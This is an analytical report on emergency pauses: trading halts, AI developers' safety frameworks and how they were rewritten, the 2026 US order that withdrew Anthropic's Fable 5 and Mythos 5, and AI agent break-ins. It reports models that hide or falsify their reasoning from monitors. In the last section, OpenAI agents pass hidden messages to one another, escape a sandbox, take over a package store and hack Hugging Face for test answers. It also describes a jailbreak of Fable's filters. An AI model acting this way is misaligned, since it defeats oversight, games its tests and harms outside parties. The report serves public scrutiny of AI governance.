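| 1998: triggers of 10%, 20% and 30% | Rising share prices had made fixed point triggers too sensitive, and the market closed early in 1997 |
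| 2012: triggers of 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500, with shorter halts that can start later in the day | The flash crash did not reach the old trigger |
| 2016–17: better opening reference prices and a new reopening process for single shares | The halts of August 2015 |
| October 2020: futures reopen five minutes before shares | Traders needed a guide to prices before shares reopened |

Regulators learned how to run a halt but had less success finding the right trigger level. They raised it after a halt that seemed unnecessary and lowered it after a crash that no halt had interrupted, a pattern the MWCB Working Group compares to a pendulum. Market-wide halts occurred on only five days between 1988 and 2021, so each revision responded mainly to the latest event.

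Pauses in single shares are common enough to study properly. Moise and Flaherty compared the price bands with the cruder pauses that the bands replaced. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares but more frequent in smaller ones, and the number of cancelled trades, which they used to measure obvious errors, did not fall. Prices tended to return to the earlier band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a temporary shortage of buyers. A regulator could use such results to judge whether a rule needs changing, without waiting for another crash. Rules that the SEC considered in 2022 also require the exchanges to take part in regular tests and analyse every market-wide halt afterwards, so a review no longer depends on somebody deciding to hold an inquiry.

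### Which other crises can be paused?

Posner objected that nobody can write a protocol for an emergency that nobody foresaw. Trading halts partly avoid this problem, because the trigger depends on how far prices have fallen and not on why. Regulators set the trigger at a 7% fall after a crash driven by computers, and eight years later the rule worked tolerably well in a pandemic. A fixed rule can therefore cope with a new emergency if all it does is give people time.

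But it can do so only where stopping does little harm. In the break-even formula for the blood check, the harm from a mistaken halt would be small, because most people lose nothing by waiting 15 minutes to sell, whereas a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait. An exchange also controls the whole market, so its halt applies equally to buyers and sellers, but a government that pauses its response to an attack gives the attackers more time. The order to land every aircraft on 11 September was closer to a trading halt, but it took much longer to carry out and could not force hijackers to comply. A company that shuts down its own AI agents has something like an exchange's control, as long as the agents run only on computers it can reach.

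Markets also produce a number every second that shows roughly how bad things are. The number can mislead, as it did in August 2015, but few other crises have anything as good. Infections show up in official counts days after people catch a virus, and no index measures the chance of a terrorist attack. Without such a number, somebody has to judge whether conditions have reached the trigger, and that person may have reasons to say they have not.

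## AI developers' advance commitments on dangerous models

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems test each model, but they have no index that shows how dangerous it is, so somebody inside the company has to judge the results. Many of these companies have published a *safety framework*, which sets out what the company will do if the results are alarming. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

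AI developers' frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company must have particular safeguards in place, and in the strictest version it must stop work until it has them. This is a form of precommitment, which the company makes before spending heavily on the model because its managers may judge less well once they have a product to sell and a rival close behind.

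### Three current triggers

The table gives one trigger each from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026). For OpenAI's trigger, the table follows the plainer wording in the company's September 2026 announcement, *Path to Astra*.

| Company | If a model can... | then the company must... |
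|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters on dangerous answers and limits on access |
| OpenAI | find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release |
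| Google DeepMind | help enough with major cyberattacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale" | write a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval before an outside release |

The first half of each promise works roughly like a rule, but the second half is often a standard, because someone has to decide what "sufficiently" or "acceptable" means. Anthropic's response is the firmest of the three, though it mainly requires the company to keep what it already has.

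Anthropic commits itself to less at a higher threshold, when AI could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. At that point, it promises to pursue its own published safety goals and report on them. It thinks every developer should by then have to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but this is only a recommendation to the industry.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its main triggers, to warn staff before a model reaches them. If a model crosses an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the main trigger, their response "may include updating the alert threshold". That is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but the company decides whether it was. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the update, criticises this reliance on internal judgment.

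### How the promises changed

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

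In its public record of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to small breaches in the first year, such as a round of tests that ended three days late. It also loosened its testing rules by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush.

Developers made some later changes when a model was close to triggering the rules. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. This explanation is plausible, but the timing gives grounds for suspicion.

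Another trigger was AI that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model met it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met it, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on subjective assessments. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without that trigger.

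The rewrite kept only the higher trigger for AI research, which Anthropic has since redefined twice. Anthropic now defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, models would advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so a doubled rate would mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. In July Anthropic added that the trigger does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

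The February rewrite also removed the promise to pause. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Some of the old requirements now appear among its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that an insider contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

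Anthropic has retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has a model past the AI research trigger and a clear lead over competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all competitors with models past the trigger have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document". Fortune (2025) reports that the company would not at that time release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". From April 2025 the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The 2023 limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the first change was smaller than it sounds. The second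 did loosen the commitment, although OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version focused more sharply on the risks that matter most. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, for example, because it no longer thought the danger fitted its definition of severe harm. The 2023 version had defined the highest level of persuasion risk as content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

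Google DeepMind has published four versions of its commitments since May 2024. It may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. All three companies therefore have a clause that lets them require less of themselves when a competitor is careless.

### Backing out or learning?

Critics conclude that a commitment does not bind a company that can rewrite it. Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders, but a company's leaders can change its framework and then follow the new version. Vague wording makes it easier for them to escape a commitment. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need about its safeguards against misuse.

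Williams and Freund add that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A company that paused would also have shown that it took the danger seriously, which might have prompted governments to act. They fear that other developers, many of whom modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will now weaken their own.

Defenders reply that developers knew very little about the models when they set the early thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. A company that kept to the original rule might have spent months on the wrong problem. Elster worried about the same rigidity in constitutions.

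A strict rule can also bias the tests it depends on. If a finding that a model has crossed a line would stop the company's work, the staff who run the tests are under pressure to find that it has not. A rule tied to a stock index does not have this problem. Williams and Freund report that this pressure was one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. It is a better reason than competition, because it would apply even to a company with no rivals.

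The argument about rivals depends on how much a pause by one company would reduce the risk from its own models and how much it would raise the risk from its rivals' models. Nobody has measured either quantity. If a pause cut the chance of a catastrophe from the company's own models by three percentage points, but let less careful companies take the lead and raised the chance of one from their models by four points, it would do harm. If the increase were only one point, the pause would be worth making. Any developer can think of itself as more careful than its rivals, and one that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe the higher figure.

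Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. Their preference seems right, but they also concede the critics' main point, that the original promise would probably not have held.

Stock exchanges also revise their triggers for halting trading, but usually after one has failed, and the regulator that approves the change has no financial stake in it. Anthropic says it dropped the entry-level researcher trigger before any model had crossed it, so nobody learned whether it would have worked.

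### Decisions that the frameworks changed

The frameworks have still affected what companies do. Anthropic credits its policy with creating a "forcing function", meaning a public goal that makes different parts of a company work on the same problem. The clearest result was the protections released with Claude Opus 4, especially the filters against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In June 2025 OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards and brought in outside experts as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology.

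The policies also led to disclosure. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met the researcher trigger, but found this hard to rule out, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Since February 2026 it has promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its most dangerous internal models as well as public ones.

The most disruptive case so far involved Astra, an OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which requires safeguards during development. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and had put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. A significant share of the work on Astra also had to wait until staff could move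 it to more secure systems.

OpenAI also set an emergency rule for itself. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. They are therefore expected to pause even if they are still unsure, which is the right default when a mistaken pause does little harm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

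On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it has given any model. Officials told reporters that Astra needed more safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). OpenAI has since released versions of Astra, so the rating changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

The framework was only partly responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI attributed it both to the evidence about Astra and to a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used software tools. The threshold made OpenAI more careful with Astra, but its earlier safeguards had failed with the other model.

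### What could hold a company to its word?

Levinson's question about who makes a president obey the constitution also applies to a chief executive and a safety framework. The simplest answer is the board. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors and whose members hold no stake in the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. But the board approved the February rewrite unanimously. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

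California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

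SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it gives reasons. The fine is small for companies of this size. A developer can also comply without using its most ambitious promises. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which leaves practices that go beyond legal requirements to the older Preparedness Framework. SB 53 probably does much less to enforce promises made in a second document, though separate documents make it clearer which duties are legal ones.

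The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to proceed with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves, as in California. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator that can examine the model is much better able to hold a developer to its commitments, as Ulysses's crew held him to his, than one that can only read the company's framework, provided that it has enough experts and is willing to use its powers. Governments can also act against a particular model without relying on a framework, as the United States did in June 2026.

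Companies could instead bind one another. Anthropic's conditional promises are a step towards this, but if two developers each promise to match the other's safeguards, both can keep their word even when both have weak safeguards. To end up with strong ones, they would have to agree on a minimum and let somebody check that they meet it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, and thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge every developer's case for safety.

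### Keeping models inside the company

In November 2026, debate turned to whether some models should ever be released to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

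The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Outsiders don't know how many of their colleagues agree. But senior figures have voiced similar fears in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This behaviour would also undermine the frameworks, because an if-then commitment is of little use if a model can distort the results of the tests meant to trigger it.

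One proposal is to reserve the strongest models for the developers' own use and sell products based on them. This would keep the models from criminals, but it would not contain a model that acts on its own, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Some existing rules would also not apply to these models. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only before an outside release. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a purely internal model may not be covered. California's SB 53 does require developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already reported, but that is a long time if the model is already in use.

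Employees could also act as a check, since a company cannot train or run a model without them. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It was also required to give its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July 2026 it lowered this requirement to at least 200 people because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

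OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. It said it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could improve security.

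## The US order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

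The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. The order is close to what defenders of discretion recommend in an emergency. A cabinet secretary acted on information the public did not have, under a statute Congress had passed to address other dangers, without first having to persuade a judge or legislator.

### What the danger was supposed to be

In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it. Fable 5 was a model for the public and had filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

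Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which relies on Reuters. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave a more specific explanation. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's filters, and that the method could produce a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused.

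Anthropic described the same discovery very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter had no details.

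Anthropic, which did not claim that its filters were perfect, distinguished a narrow *jailbreak*, which gets past the filters for one kind of task, from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

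Much of this disagreement was about what the models could do, which somebody could have checked quickly. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, because they could use GPT-5.5 instead. But Commerce had a much stronger case if Fable could turn a flaw into a weapon. The government never explained publicly what it had found, and Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* on 1 July that even Anthropic still did not know.

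The circumstances do not settle the matter. Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success, so if it did raise the alarm, it had little reason to exaggerate. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had also been arguing with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in February had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a district court threw out the label in August, but in September an appeals court ruled in a parallel case that the Pentagon had acted reasonably.

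None of this proves that Commerce wanted to punish Anthropic. But Holmes had warned that outsiders cannot tell why a government is keeping something secret, and in June they could not tell whether the government was protecting a source or hiding a weak case or a grudge.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's regulations let it send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for something the company could previously do without one. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

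The power was quick to use but fitted the case badly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from specified countries, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. He also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it work. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

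The department could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

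Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items, and a model's instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. But that would justify blocking only dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House doubted that existing law covered it.

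No court resolved these questions before the order ended. Anthropic complied and did not sue, according to HSF Kramer. It needed the same officials to restore access, so it may have thought negotiating was safer. One customer, Legion Legaltech, did sue on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Vermeule expected judges to stretch the law in emergencies, but in this case the executive did so.

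### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic said the order recalled a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Its other models stayed available, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, so most people probably had to use a weaker model for less than three weeks. Businesses that had built products on Fable had a harder time. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the suspension fell into a gap in typical contracts, which give customers credits for short outages and may let them leave after long ones.

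The order may also have worked against its purpose. Anthropic says people who defend computer systems use this kind of flaw-finding every day. Rozenshtein observes that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers best able to repair the filters.

On 26 June the government let some vetted users have Mythos 5 back, HSF Kramer reports. Four days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that Commerce had reviewed the national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government.

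The public record is too thin to show what the review found. If Anthropic repaired a serious weakness that it had earlier refused to fix, the order worked, and a slower procedure might have left the weakness open for longer. If Commerce later concluded that the jailbreak was trivial, hundreds of millions of people lost a product because nobody had first run the same test on GPT-5.5. It is also unclear how long the government had known about the jailbreak before it sent the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. If those talks took days, the government had more time to get a second opinion than the speed of the shutdown suggests.

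### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the letter. As Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They were then to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers the most important clause to be the one stating that the order did not authorise any mandatory licensing. The order cited no statute that could have supported such a requirement.

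On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

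The GPT-5.6 request was a much better use of discretion than the order against Fable. It delayed a general launch by 12 days, but it took no model away from people who already depended on it, and it let officials look for problems before the public had access. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival's best models off the market, so it can hardly have seen the request as optional. The liberal Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited release.

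The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Posner's defence of secret rules supports withholding part of it. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking test could train its model to do badly on them, so keeping the test classified makes sense. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing which official makes the decision, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have difficulty finding out if the list were unpublished.

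### Two bills for the next emergency

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop models. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and that this power should come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create such a power. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic wrote a rival draft and circulated it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. The table compares the emergency powers in the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) with those in press accounts of Anthropic's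 draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026; Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026; The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control |
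| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce petitions |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable any number of times | None reported |
| Review | A hearing inside the department, then a court once there is a final order | The judge decides every question without deferring to Commerce |

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to warn Anthropic and let it fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to describe the circumstances that created the risk, what would end the order and, if a repair was possible, what Anthropic should repair. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. At a hearing, Lutnick would have had to show Anthropic all the information he had relied on and prove that the evidence was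 adequate.

These duties would have exposed the weak point in the government's case, if there was one. To meet the trigger, Lutnick would have had to connect a narrow jailbreak to a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. It is hard to make that connection in writing without asking whether rival models can do the same thing.

However, the bill is vague about how much that comparison should count. A cyber weapon counts towards the trigger only if the model gives help that is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5. But the bill's exception for information available elsewhere does not apply if the other source is an AI model of this general kind. A judge might therefore have to decide whether a rival's chatbot makes dangerous help "publicly available".

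The FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce restrict only certain uses or users, or allow a model to stay online with a particular safeguard. That would have allowed a narrower order, such as one that blocked Fable from examining code until Anthropic had improved the filters, but would not have guaranteed one. The June order formally applied only to foreigners, but it became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A requirement to hear from the company first would have helped, since Anthropic could have explained this problem before the order took effect.

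The bill would not necessarily have restored Fable any sooner. Anthropic could have applied at once to have the order withdrawn, and Lutnick would have had 14 days to answer, until 26 June. He could have taken 30 days to decide after a request for a hearing. The order could have stayed in force until 27 July, longer than the real one did, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds until he issued a final order. The bill mainly adds a duty to explain, and an expiry date in case the government does not change its mind on its own.

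The limits that apply after an order is issued are fairly weak. The same secretary can renew an order every 90 days by making a new finding. Congress is notified but doesn't vote, whereas Ackerman's scheme would require ever larger legislative majorities to renew emergency powers. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is meant to prevent another improvised order, but it applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. A future secretary could do the same and keep using export controls, much as South Africa's government sidestepped its emergency rules during the pandemic.

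Anthropic's draft would make a repeat of June much harder. Commerce would have to make its case to a judge before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim objects that the judge must consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, adds that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge would already have to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The draft's rigidity is a bigger problem. States could not suspend models on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Commerce could never set standards for what counts as safe, so only Congress could correct a mistake.

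Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted the bill to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. That fear is reasonable after the June order, but Anthropic would also have to obey the rules it wrote. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law.

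Whether a judge should rule before Commerce acts depends on how likely a disaster is during the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge needs two days, a mistaken shutdown would cost $100 million, and an attack would cost $1 billion. If an attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening in those two days, waiting costs $1 million on average, which is worthwhile if the judge has more than a 1% chance of preventing a mistaken shutdown. If the chance of an attack is one in ten, waiting costs $100 million on average, and Commerce should act at once even if the judge never makes a mistake.

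Nobody can know in advance which kind of case will come up, so it would make sense to let Commerce act immediately but require it to persuade a judge within a few days. Neither bill does this. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval at the start, and the FRONTIER Act can keep judges out for 45 days.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Congress would need to decide which department is in charge before it could sensibly pass both this bill and the FRONTIER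 Act. Anthropic already had the ability to shut off its models in June, and it shut off the two models within hours because they ran on computers the company could control.

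## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

When an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, the company that runs it has to notice the break-in itself, because the government sends no letter about it. The company also has to stop the agent and tell the people affected.

Several times in 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered or interfered with outside systems, which neither company intended. The table gives the main dates for four cases. Most come from the companies' own reports, which can cover only the incidents they found.

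| Case | Agents act | Developer finds out | Containment | Those affected are told | Public is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | from 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | repairs under way by 14 September | 10 September | 24 September |
| Cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) | one in January, others from April | 23–24 July; August for the January case | 23 July | from 27 July | 30 July; September for the January case |
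| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | by 7 October | October | 7 October | 9 October |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal OpenAI team saw signs of both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

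The shared store crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test, and copied some of its private code.

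Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice its agent's role until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools. One agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same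 incident.

### Medicare, the test incidents and the police tip

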